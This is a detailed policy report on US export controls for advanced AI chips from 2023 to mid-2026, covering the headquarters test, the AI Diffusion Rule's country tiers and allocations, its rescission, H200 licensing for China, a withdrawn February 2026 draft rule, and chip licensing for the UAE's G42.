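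Chip factories also had to consider where their customers were headquartered, because a factory might produce a controlled chip without being told the chip's capabilities. BIS told factories to look more closely if a customer based in Macau or a D:5 country ordered a chip that would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A factory could resolve the doubt by establishing that the chip fell outside the controls.

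BIS did not say exactly how to identify a company's headquarters or ultimate parent. It asked for public comment on the definition and on whether exporters could get the necessary information. It addressed the test again in guidance issued in May 2026.

The test had a larger gap because it applied to the company receiving the chips, not to the people using them remotely. A Chinese developer could rent computing power from a Malaysian-owned data center without any chips going to a Chinese company. One commenter on the 2022 rule had warned that customers in China could send their work to computers in other countries. BIS replied that it shared the concern. In the October 2023 rule, it asked cloud providers whether they could identify customers developing powerful AI models, but it did not restrict the rental of computing power.

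### The notification exception for weaker chips

The October 2023 rule did not require an individual license for every controlled chip. According to CSET's *BIS 2023 Update Explainer*, from a research center at Georgetown University, BIS opened the exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) to two kinds of chips:

- data-center chips in the weaker 3A090.b band
- chips powerful enough for 3A090.a that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centers

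Two Nvidia products with the same chip design faced different export rules because they were intended for different markets. The L40S is a data-center card with a dense 8-bit speed of about 733 trillion operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,900. The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for video games, with a speed of about 661 trillion and a TPP of about 5,300. Both exceeded the 4,800 threshold and fell under 3A090.a. An exporter needed an individual license to send the L40S to the UAE, but could send the RTX 4090 there under NAC.

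The conditions for using NAC depended on the destination. For a country in D:1 or D:4, such as the UAE, the exporter needed a written purchase order but did not have to notify BIS. For Macau or a D:5 country, the exporter had to notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then reviewed the sale, and on the 25th day the exporter received either a confirmation number or a refusal. One notification could cover several shipments under the same purchase order. After a refusal, the exporter could still apply for a license.

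NAC did not cover sales to military buyers or for military uses, even in countries where the exporter did not have to notify BIS. It could override the headquarters test, but not most other restrictions on buyers and uses, such as the Entity List. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany might therefore receive an RTX 4090 under NAC, but not an L40S.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to produce about 3,000 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) notifications and about 200 extra license applications a year. The notifications let officials learn about sales of weaker chips to China and stop individual sales without requiring a license for every one.

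### Approved data centers, from October 2024

In the newly restricted countries, each data-center project could require its own licenses, even though BIS presumed approval. This had made it harder for businesses to build data centers with American technology in many countries, according to *New Data Center Validated End User Program*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding. In September 2024, BIS offered data-center operators an alternative. It would review an operator once and then let exporters supply it without individual licenses.

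The new program extended an older one called Validated End User, under which BIS approved particular foreign companies to receive particular goods. Some of these companies were in China. In 2023, the list included AMD's offices in Shanghai and Beijing and three factories of a Shanghai chipmaker, with the exact goods and addresses for each company. The data-center version took effect on October 2, 2024, and was not open to sites in China or other D:5 countries, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's client alert *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

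An applicant had to satisfy a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS promised a "thorough" review and said it might ask about the operator's customers, security measures and export-compliance procedures. The data center's host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure".

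A published list gave each approved operator's name and address and the goods it could receive. Any exporter could make shipments that matched the listing without an individual license. The program covered AI chips and other controlled goods that a data center needs, but not military items in the "600 series", according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Data Center Validated End User Program*.

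The program was useful mainly in countries such as Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam, where data centers needed licenses for AI chips. Malaysian and German operators could usually buy the same chips without applying. The license requirement still applied to approved data centers, but the authorization replaced individual licenses. It resembled a license exception, except that it covered only a named operator at a named address, and other buyers in the same country still needed licenses.

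## The AI Diffusion Rule and its three tiers, January to May 2025

At the end of 2024, a data-center company in Poland, India or Malaysia could still buy any number of H100s without a license, provided it had no parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration moved to end this with the AI Diffusion Rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a license to send a 3A090.a chip to any country, though it also created several ways to avoid applying for one. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15.

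Until then, BIS had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips away from particular countries. With the AI Diffusion Rule, it also sought to control where anyone could gather enough of them to train the most advanced AI models. "Diffusion" in the rule's title refers to the worldwide spread of such models and the means to build them.

The worldwide license requirement covered 3A090.a chips, the computers that contain them and the related ".z" products. The less powerful 3A090.b chips remained under the country-based requirement of October 2023. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule, so an AI chip made in Taiwan was subject to the EAR wherever it was going.

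### Eighteen favored destinations

BIS chose 18 foreign destinations for the best treatment and put them on a new list, Supplement No. 5 to Part 740, instead of using Country Group A:5. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. According to BIS, all 18 governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and companies there were likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies.

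Lawyers soon called the resulting groups tiers. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists Macau and 22 countries in the bottom tier and puts every country that is not in the top or bottom tier in the middle one.

| Tier | Members | Treatment of 3A090.a data-center chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and the 18 destinations | License exception, after the buyer signs a certification |
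| Middle | All other countries | License exception for small orders; otherwise a license within a national limit, or approved status for the data-center operator |
| Bottom | Macau and the D:5 countries, including China | License required, with a presumption of denial, as before |

A:5 had 37 members at the time, and only 17 of them reached the top tier. The eighteenth destination, Taiwan, was in A:6. The other 20 members of A:5 fell into the middle tier:

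- in NATO: Bulgaria, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Türkiye
- outside NATO: Argentina, Austria, India and Switzerland

These countries could still receive military aircraft parts under STA, but for AI chips the rule put them in the same group as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. Israel, Singapore and Mexico, all in A:6, were in the middle tier too.

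### License-free by exception in the top tier

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, announced that "no restrictions" would apply to chip sales to the 18 allies and partners. But the rule would have introduced a license requirement for sales to a German buyer, for example, unless the sale met the conditions of a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization.

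The buyer had to be located in a top-tier country, and so did its headquarters and the headquarters of its ultimate parent. A Polish company's data center in Germany therefore did not qualify. Before the first shipment, the buyer had to sign a certification that it would not, without permission from BIS:

- send the chips to any use or user that the EAR prohibit
- transfer them to a company located or headquartered outside the top tier
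- rent them to such a company for training an AI model above a set size

A buyer had to sign the certification only once. The exporter sent it to BIS if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined TPP of 253 million, about 16,000 H100s.

### The national allocation and the exception for small orders

In the middle tier, BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. After that, it would apply a policy of denial. The allocation equals about 49,900 H100s. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, cites nearly the same number from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Every middle-tier country, including India and Iceland, got the same allocation.

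The allocation covered the whole three-year period and did not renew each year. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count against it, and chips that broke down or left the country stopped counting. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and a license would normally last one year instead of the usual four. These two rules would have made it hard for companies to reserve part of a country's allocation without a real sale.

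The Low Processing Performance exception let smaller buyers receive chips without a license, up to 26.9 million TPP a year each, or 1,699 H100s. These chips did not count against the national allocation. BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and collect a statement that the buyer was within its limit. For a shipment of more than about 200 H100s, the exporter also had to notify BIS in advance.

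The rule was inconsistent about whether buyers in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam could use this exception. The exception ruled out only Macau, the D:5 countries and companies based there. But BIS did not add it to the closed list of exceptions that exporters may use to ship these chips to D:1 and D:4 countries.

Two further exceptions limited the disruption to trade. One covered private companies that develop, manufacture or store the chips outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The other, Advanced Computing Authorized, already covered graphics cards such as the RTX 4090 in D:1 and D:4 countries. BIS extended it to the rest of the world except Macau and the D:5 countries.

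### Two kinds of approved data-center operator

A country could receive more chips than its allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divided its 2024 program for approved data centers into two, and chips for operators in either program did not count against the host country's allocation (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

The first kind, the National Validated End User, was open to companies based anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. A company needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build, and each approval had its own limit, which rose over time. The table shows the rule's limits for selected quarters, with the equivalent number of H100s.

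| Period | Limit per company and country, in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS set these limits at the cluster size it expected to be about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models would need. Several national validated operators could work in one country, each with its own limit. Two in Malaysia could together have had 640,000 H100s by 2027, almost 13 times the country's allocation.

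The second kind, the Universal Validated End User, was for companies based in the United States or another top-tier country. One approval let such a company build data centers anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, within limits on how it distributed its own computing power:

- no more than 25 percent outside the top tier
- no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country
- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States

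An American cloud company with a million H100s could have placed up to 500,000 of them abroad, including up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries and up to 70,000 in any one of those countries. Those 70,000 chips would have exceeded the allocation that all the unapproved buyers in that country had to share. The rule therefore favored large American cloud companies over local ones, unless the local ones obtained national status.

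### How Poland might have used up its allocation

The following purchases are invented, but the limits come from the rule. Poland starts with 790 million TPP.

| Buyer in Poland | Chips | Route | TPP | Allocation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 1,000 H100s | Small-order exception | 15.8 million | 790 million |
| Polish cloud company | 20,000 H100s | License | 316.6 million | 473.4 million |
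| Telephone company | 7,000 GB300 graphics processors | License | 420 million | 53.4 million |
| American cloud company | 60,000 H100s | Universal status | 949.9 million | 53.4 million |

If a Polish AI company then applied for 10,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of 158.3 million, BIS would presume approval for only about 3,370 of them, because those would exhaust the allocation. The company could buy another 1,699 in the same year under the small-order exception, for a total of about half of what it wanted.

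To get the rest, it could apply for national validated status, which would take its chips out of the allocation. It could also rent computing power from the American company. Or, if the Polish government gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could raise the allocation by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP.

In this example, the telephone company has about a third as many chips as the cloud company but uses more of the allocation. TrendForce reports a CSIS warning that the limits might effectively shrink as hardware improved, and the GB300 shows one way this could happen. Each GB300 graphics processor has a TPP of 60,000 because of its speed at 4 bits, so a country's whole allocation would cover only about 13,200 of them. For work at 8 bits, they would provide about a third less computing power than the 49,900 H100s that the same allocation would allow.

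### What approved operators had to do

Both kinds of operator had to meet requirements that BIS set out in a new supplement to the EAR. Their data centers had to comply with the security controls of FedRAMP High, the standard for American government cloud services that handle the most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify their compliance every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes.

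An operator also had to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in China or other bottom-tier countries. It had to report investors from those countries, except for very small stakes, and could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for those countries' governments, armed forces or intelligence services. It had to account for the chips at each facility twice a year. A national validated operator also had to identify its customers and explain how it could verify that the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers.

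BIS postponed the main requirements on data-center, AI and staff security until January 15, 2026.

### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted AI model weights, under a new classification, 4E091. Weights are the numbers that are set during training and determine what a model produces. Anyone who obtains them can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards, and BIS reasoned that a single theft could spread copies around the world.

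The classification applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations whose developers had not published the weights. It excluded any model less capable than the best model with published weights, so the control would loosen as published models improved.

The rule required a license to send controlled model weights to any country. Under the Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception, companies based in the top tier could receive the weights without a license, and could store them in middle-tier countries if the facility met the main security requirements. BIS would review license applications for companies based anywhere else with a presumption of denial. The foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that foreign developers trained abroad on controlled chips.

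The rule did not restrict using a trained model over the internet. A bank in Brazil could still send questions to an American model, but the developer needed a license to give the bank the model's weights.

### The case for the rule

BIS based the rule on the fact that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips. If BIS controlled where companies could build these clusters, it could keep the training in places where theft and misuse were less likely. Approved operators could not train a model covered by 4E091 outside the top tier without permission. BIS argued that this would also give officials time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the technology spread.

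The exception for small orders fits this reasoning well. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed, 1,699 H100s would take nearly five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The national allocation fits it less well, since 49,900 H100s would need only about two months. A developer that gathered a country's whole allocation in one cluster could have trained a model of the size that BIS treated as advanced. BIS was relying on the leading developers having moved to much larger clusters by then.

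According to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, most existing and planned AI data-center capacity was already in the top tier, mainly in the United States. SemiAnalysis expected the rule to hurt developers with large data-center projects in the middle tier, and named the Malaysian state of Johor, India, Brazil and the Middle East. The limits would have done more to keep capacity from shifting to such places later than to change where it was in 2025.

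The second argument concerned diversion. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying that the rule would keep the most advanced AI technology "out of the hands of our foreign adversaries". BIS again pointed to Chinese companies' purchases through foreign subsidiaries, again without estimating their size. A worldwide requirement would have let officials see where large numbers of chips were going, which the 2023 rules did not do for countries like Malaysia.

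The small-order exception left a gap. Ten front companies with no common parent could together have ordered nearly 17,000 H100s a year without a license. They would have had to lie in their certifications, and BIS would have received notice of the larger shipments, but it would not have reviewed the buyers in advance.

Officials also wanted to use access to chips as leverage. A government that signed an arrangement with Washington could double its allocation, and the White House expected it to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. Companies had a similar reason to accept the security conditions, because validated status let them obtain far more chips. BIS listed no governments as having given assurances when it published the rule, and the rule ended too soon to know how many would have signed.

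### The objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had received 67 public comments by mid-May, including one from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade group of the American chip industry. SIA (2025) called the rule "poorly calibrated" and wrote that BIS had drafted it without accurate data or industry expertise and that it put American leadership in chips and AI at risk.

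BIS had written that the controls would address "only the starkest risks" at the frontier of AI and would leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. SIA called this "simply incorrect" and objected that the licensing system and country quotas covered mainstream products, including consumer goods and older chips already in use around the world, regardless of the buyer's purpose or the size of the cluster.

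SIA was right about the scope of the license requirement. BIS had kept the 2023 threshold of 4,800 TPP, so even a single A100, a 2020 Nvidia chip with a TPP of 4,992, needed a license or an exception everywhere. But the exceptions would have considerably reduced the requirement's effect. Exporters could still ship the RTX 4090, a gaming card, to Poland under Advanced Computing Authorized, and the White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fall within the small-order limit.

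That expectation concerned the number of orders, but a few very large orders can account for most of the chips, and the rule would have restricted those orders. BIS estimated that the whole rule would add only 800 submissions to its paperwork, a low number for a system covering the world's trade in AI chips.

The ranking of allies was harder to defend. BIS published the two criteria for the top tier but no assessment of individual countries, so a government in the middle tier could not tell which criterion it had failed or how to meet it. Signing an arrangement with the US government would double a country's allocation but not move it into the top tier.

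The ranking also divided the European Union's single market, with ten of the 27 member states in the top tier and 17 in the middle. A German company that received chips under the top-tier exception would have needed permission from BIS to sell them to a company in Austria or Poland. Under the 2023 rules, it could have made either sale without a license.

### The announcement of May 13, 2025

The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

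The first two reasons largely match SIA's complaints. BIS published no evidence for them in the announcement, and it had no record of the rule's effects because nobody had yet had to comply. The third follows more directly from the rule's text, which placed 20 A:5 countries below the top tier.

Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. He did not name the countries or explain how the administration would choose them. BIS said it would issue a replacement rule.

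Despite its title, the announcement did not repeal the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a law firm's client notice, reported that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission, which BIS still had to complete by publishing a regulation. Until then, the worldwide license requirement remained in the EAR, while BIS kept enforcing the older controls on China and on the D:1 and D:4 countries.

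## Controls without a replacement rule, May 2025 to June 2026

The worldwide license requirement for 3A090.a chips stayed in section 742.6 of the regulations for 18 months after BIS announced that it would not enforce it. An exporter who read only the regulations would therefore have wrongly concluded that exports to most of the world needed a license.

The table compares the rules as written with the October 2023 version that BIS enforced, for an order of H100s. It applies to a buyer that has no headquarters or parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, has no approved data-center status and faces no other restriction.

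| Destination | Regulations as written | What BIS enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | License, unless the buyer signed the certification for Artificial Intelligence Authorization | No license requirement |
| Malaysia | License within a national allocation, unless the order fit the small-order exception | No license requirement |
| Saudi Arabia | License within a national allocation | License, without the allocation |

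For Germany and Malaysia, this was a third kind of license-free access. The regulations required a license, and a shipment might not qualify for any exception, but BIS had promised not to enforce the requirement. Exporters were relying on a press release, which BIS could withdraw without amending the regulations.

A cautious exporter could sometimes satisfy both versions. For shipments to Germany, it could collect the certification anyway. For shipments to Malaysia, it could keep each buyer below 1,699 H100s a year and follow the exception's other conditions. But if a Malaysian data center wanted 20,000 chips, the exporter could satisfy both versions only by applying for a license that BIS wasn't asking for.

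In May 2026, Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must send new rules to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before they take effect, and BIS had not done so. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a blanket decision not to enforce a regulation can count as a rule if it effectively suspends licensing and reporting requirements.

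The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect because no valid action had excused companies from complying. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, wrote that this irregularity did not change the status quo for companies following the earlier rules. The two views are compatible, because the legal duty may have survived even though the agency responsible for enforcing it had told its officials not to enforce it.

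### Training AI models for Chinese customers

On the day it suspended the rule, BIS also addressed the rental of computing power, which the 2023 rules had left alone. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that existing restrictions on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence could cover the training of AI models for companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. It listed three activities that might require a license:

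- sending advanced chips to a cloud or data-center provider that will use them to train models for such companies
- transferring chips that a provider already has, if the new user or use involves such training
- support or services from a "U.S. person", such as an American engineer or company, that may assist such training

Each could require a license only if the company or person involved had "knowledge" that the model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. A Malaysian data center could therefore still train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer. The provider might struggle to predict how a customer would use a more general model, but BIS warned companies not to "self-blind" to avoid needing a license.

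BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" such purposes, even if the companies had broken no rule. That standard is looser than the one for requiring a license, and it gave foreign providers a reason to turn away Chinese customers they could lawfully serve.

In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the statement as a warning about both training and inference (the use of a model after training), but the three activities in the statement involve only training.

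### The headquarters test and the guidance of May 31, 2026

BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also created doubt about the headquarters test, the main barrier to chip purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In 2023, BIS put this test in section 744.23, which deals with buyers and uses, and applied it to both 3A090.a and 3A090.b chips. The AI Diffusion Rule later required a license to send 3A090.a chips to anyone abroad. Those chips no longer needed a separate test, so BIS moved the 3A090.a part of the test into the worldwide requirement in section 742.6.

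Four months later, BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, and exporters asked whether it had also stopped enforcing the headquarters test. Section 744.23 still contained the test for the weaker 3A090.b chips. On one reading of the rules, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia now needed a license for the weaker chips but not for Nvidia's best chips.

On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporting 3A090.a chips to a subsidiary covered by the headquarters test required a license wherever the subsidiary operated. BIS reasoned that the requirement dated from November 17, 2023, and that the AI Diffusion Rule had only moved it within the regulations. BIS's promise not to enforce the rule covered only what the rule had added, so exporters to any buyer covered by that test still had to obtain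 licenses unless one of the few permitted exceptions applied.

A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Chris McGuire, a State Department technology policy official under President Biden, disagreed. According to Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*, he argued that Chinese companies had probably been buying the chips at scale, and that this was legal because BIS had never updated its regulations to state what it was enforcing.

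The regulations as written required a license for these sales throughout, so McGuire's argument depends on how far the press release went. The release gives him some support because it directed officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and made no exception for older requirements that the rule had moved. But BIS later acted as if the headquarters test still applied. Its January 2026 rule on chips for China kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, which would have had little purpose if most of them needed no license. An exporter could have correctly inferred from that rule that the test still applied, but BIS did not say so directly until more than a year after the press release.

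The number of chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime is unknown. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, called the problem a "potential loophole" and gave no estimate. Tom's Hardware cites one unnamed source who told the *South China Morning Post* that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, but nobody has published shipping records to support that figure.

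BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise complied with the EAR to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of the chips "until further notice". Without this relief, an operator might have broken the law by repairing its own servers, because one of the EAR's general prohibitions covers dealing in goods that a person knows were part of a violation. The relief did not cover new purchases.

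The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that BIS's guidance did not define a bona fide operator or settle whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent", a question exporters had been asking since 2023. The answer could affect how the rules apply to a joint venture between a Chinese and a Singaporean company, for example. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, advised exporters to trace the ownership of all their customers, wherever they operated, and to consider voluntarily reporting past shipments to BIS.

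### H200s for China, from January 2026

BIS maintained the presumption of denial for Chinese subsidiaries abroad but relaxed its policy for buyers in China itself. The January 2026 rule introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, qualifies for this review, as does AMD's MI325X. Newer chips such as the GB300 exceed the limits.

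To qualify for this review, an exporter had to show several things:

- Sales to China would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau would be no more than half of what American customers had received for use in the United States since the product's launch.
- The chips were not for military users or uses, and the buyer would screen the people using them remotely.
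- An independent American laboratory would test samples from each shipment in the United States.

The volume limit applied to each product separately. If a manufacturer had delivered a million units of a chip to American customers, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China, and the limit would rise with further American sales.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments directly from Taiwan to China, so Taiwanese-made chips had to pass through the United States for testing. Pillsbury reports that, alongside the rule, President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips within narrow performance ranges, including the H200 and MI325X.

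Under this combination, a Chinese company could get case-by-case review for H200s it wanted to install in Shanghai, while its subsidiary in Malaysia or Germany faced a presumption of denial for the same chips. BIS did not explain the difference, although it could have applied the rule's testing and supply conditions just as easily to a shipment to Malaysia.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made license records public in November 2026. They show that between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought permission to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026).

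Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. The January rule excluded military users, but it used the definitions in the EAR rather than the Pentagon's list.

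EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", so approval did not mean delivery. Even so, BIS had approved more than 17 times as many chips for China in six months as the 49,900 H100s in the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year allocation for a country such as Poland.

### The draft rule of February 2026

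BIS had promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, and its regulatory agenda described the plan. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad. On February 26, 2026, the White House office that reviews regulations listed a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation". The draft was 129 pages long and was BIS's sixth version, according to a source cited in Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026).

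The draft would have required American permission for AI chip exports to almost every country, as the AI Diffusion Rule had. But the conditions depended mainly on how many chips a buyer wanted. The Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis, who saw a document describing the plan, gave these levels:

| Size of installation | Reported conditions |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Possible exemption from licensing, if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster |
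| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Possible visits by US export-control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment by the foreign country in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

Tom's Hardware reported the thresholds in terms of Nvidia's GB300. If each graphics processor counted as one chip, 1,000 of them would have a combined TPP of 60 million, more than twice what the AI Diffusion Rule let a small buyer receive in a year. An installation of 100,000 would have a TPP of 6 billion, which is over seven times a middle-tier country's three-year allocation and more than the rule would have let a national validated operator install in one country by 2027.

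The draft would therefore have affected the old tiers in opposite ways. A Polish or Indian buyer might have obtained far more chips than under the AI Diffusion Rule, since the reported terms included no national cap. A German or Japanese buyer would have lost its broad exception and, for a large project, needed its government to negotiate with Washington. All buyers would also have had less certainty. According to *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits* (Eastland, 2026), the old rule set numerical limits in advance, while the draft would have led to case-by-case reviews. The document Reuters saw did not mention model weights, which the old rule had controlled.

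Chip companies had welcomed the end of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule and did not want a similar system in its place. The industry considered the draft too restrictive, and an industry source called it "diffusion 2.0" in an interview with Axios. People familiar with the draft told Reuters that it seemed "quite burdensome", a criticism the Commerce Department had also made of the Biden rule.

The risk for allied governments was that Washington would use the licenses to extract concessions. Saif Khan, a national security official under Biden who had moved to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help prevent diversion to China and make the largest AI computing sites more secure. But he thought its worldwide scope raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies. The investment condition supports his concern, because investing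 in US data centers does not make chips in allied countries harder to steal or resell. The inspections and software limits were more clearly connected to security.

The White House distanced itself from the draft within days of its submission. An official told Axios that the proposal did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls or the administration's policy of encouraging exports. On March 13, the Commerce Department withdrew the draft without giving a reason. An unnamed US official said it "was always a draft", and a former official attributed the withdrawal to differing views within the administration, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

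In a social media post on March 5, 2026, the Commerce Department said that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach behind its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. BIS had still not removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the Code of Federal Regulations when the law firm Miller & Chevalier reviewed the rules in mid-2026.

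## Chips for the Gulf by individual license, 2023 to June 2026

The agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE that the Commerce Department hoped to formalize in March 2026 grew out of almost three years of licensing decisions. Both countries were in D:4, so their data centers needed licenses for chips such as the H100. Governments and companies announced gigawatt-scale projects in the Gulf, but the chips BIS licensed would have filled only a small part of them and arrived slowly.

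### The letters of 2023 and Microsoft's first licenses

BIS first extended the chip controls to the Gulf without changing its published regulations. It used "informed" letters to notify individual companies that they needed a license for certain sales. Nvidia disclosed its letter in a filing of August 28, 2023. It expected no immediate material effect on its results, either because its Gulf orders were small or because other customers would take the chips. The New Arab reported that AMD had received a similar letter.

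Al-Monitor (2023) said the chips were on a "no-export" list for some Middle Eastern countries. The Commerce Department answered that the administration "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East". According to Reuters' *U.S. says it has not blocked chip sales to Middle East* (2023), neither Nvidia nor AMD said whether the government had refused it a license. Commerce's answer was narrowly correct, because a license requirement lets officials block a sale but does not itself block one.

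Despite the presumption of approval in the October 2023 rule, licenses for the Gulf were hard to get. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, describes the rule as "effectively barring" Nvidia's best chips from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and reports that it halted or delayed major projects.

The US still licensed some exports. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it had been one of the few companies to obtain licenses for the UAE under President Biden. It used them to install a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips equivalent to 21,500 A100s. Measured by TPP, that is about 6,800 H100s, or roughly a seventh of what the AI Diffusion Rule would later have allowed a middle-tier country over three years.

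### G42's Chinese suppliers and the Microsoft investment

The main Emirati buyer was G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose businesses include data centers, spacecraft and genomics. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a member of the royal family. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to "closely examine" whether G42 belonged on a trade blacklist. According to OODA Loop, he alleged that G42 had relationships with blacklisted Chinese firms, including Huawei.

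G42 chose to move toward the United States. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that around that time G42 promised American lawmakers it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. SiliconANGLE (2024) cited a report that the investment had required negotiation with the Biden administration and that G42 had agreed to remove Huawei hardware from its AI systems.

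The two companies also signed what Microsoft (2024) called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is a contract between the companies, which drafted it in consultation with both governments. Microsoft says that it commits both of them to meet or exceed American standards in several areas:

- cybersecurity and the physical security of data centers
- export controls and technology transfer
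- data protection and responsible AI
- "know your customer" checks on who is using the computers

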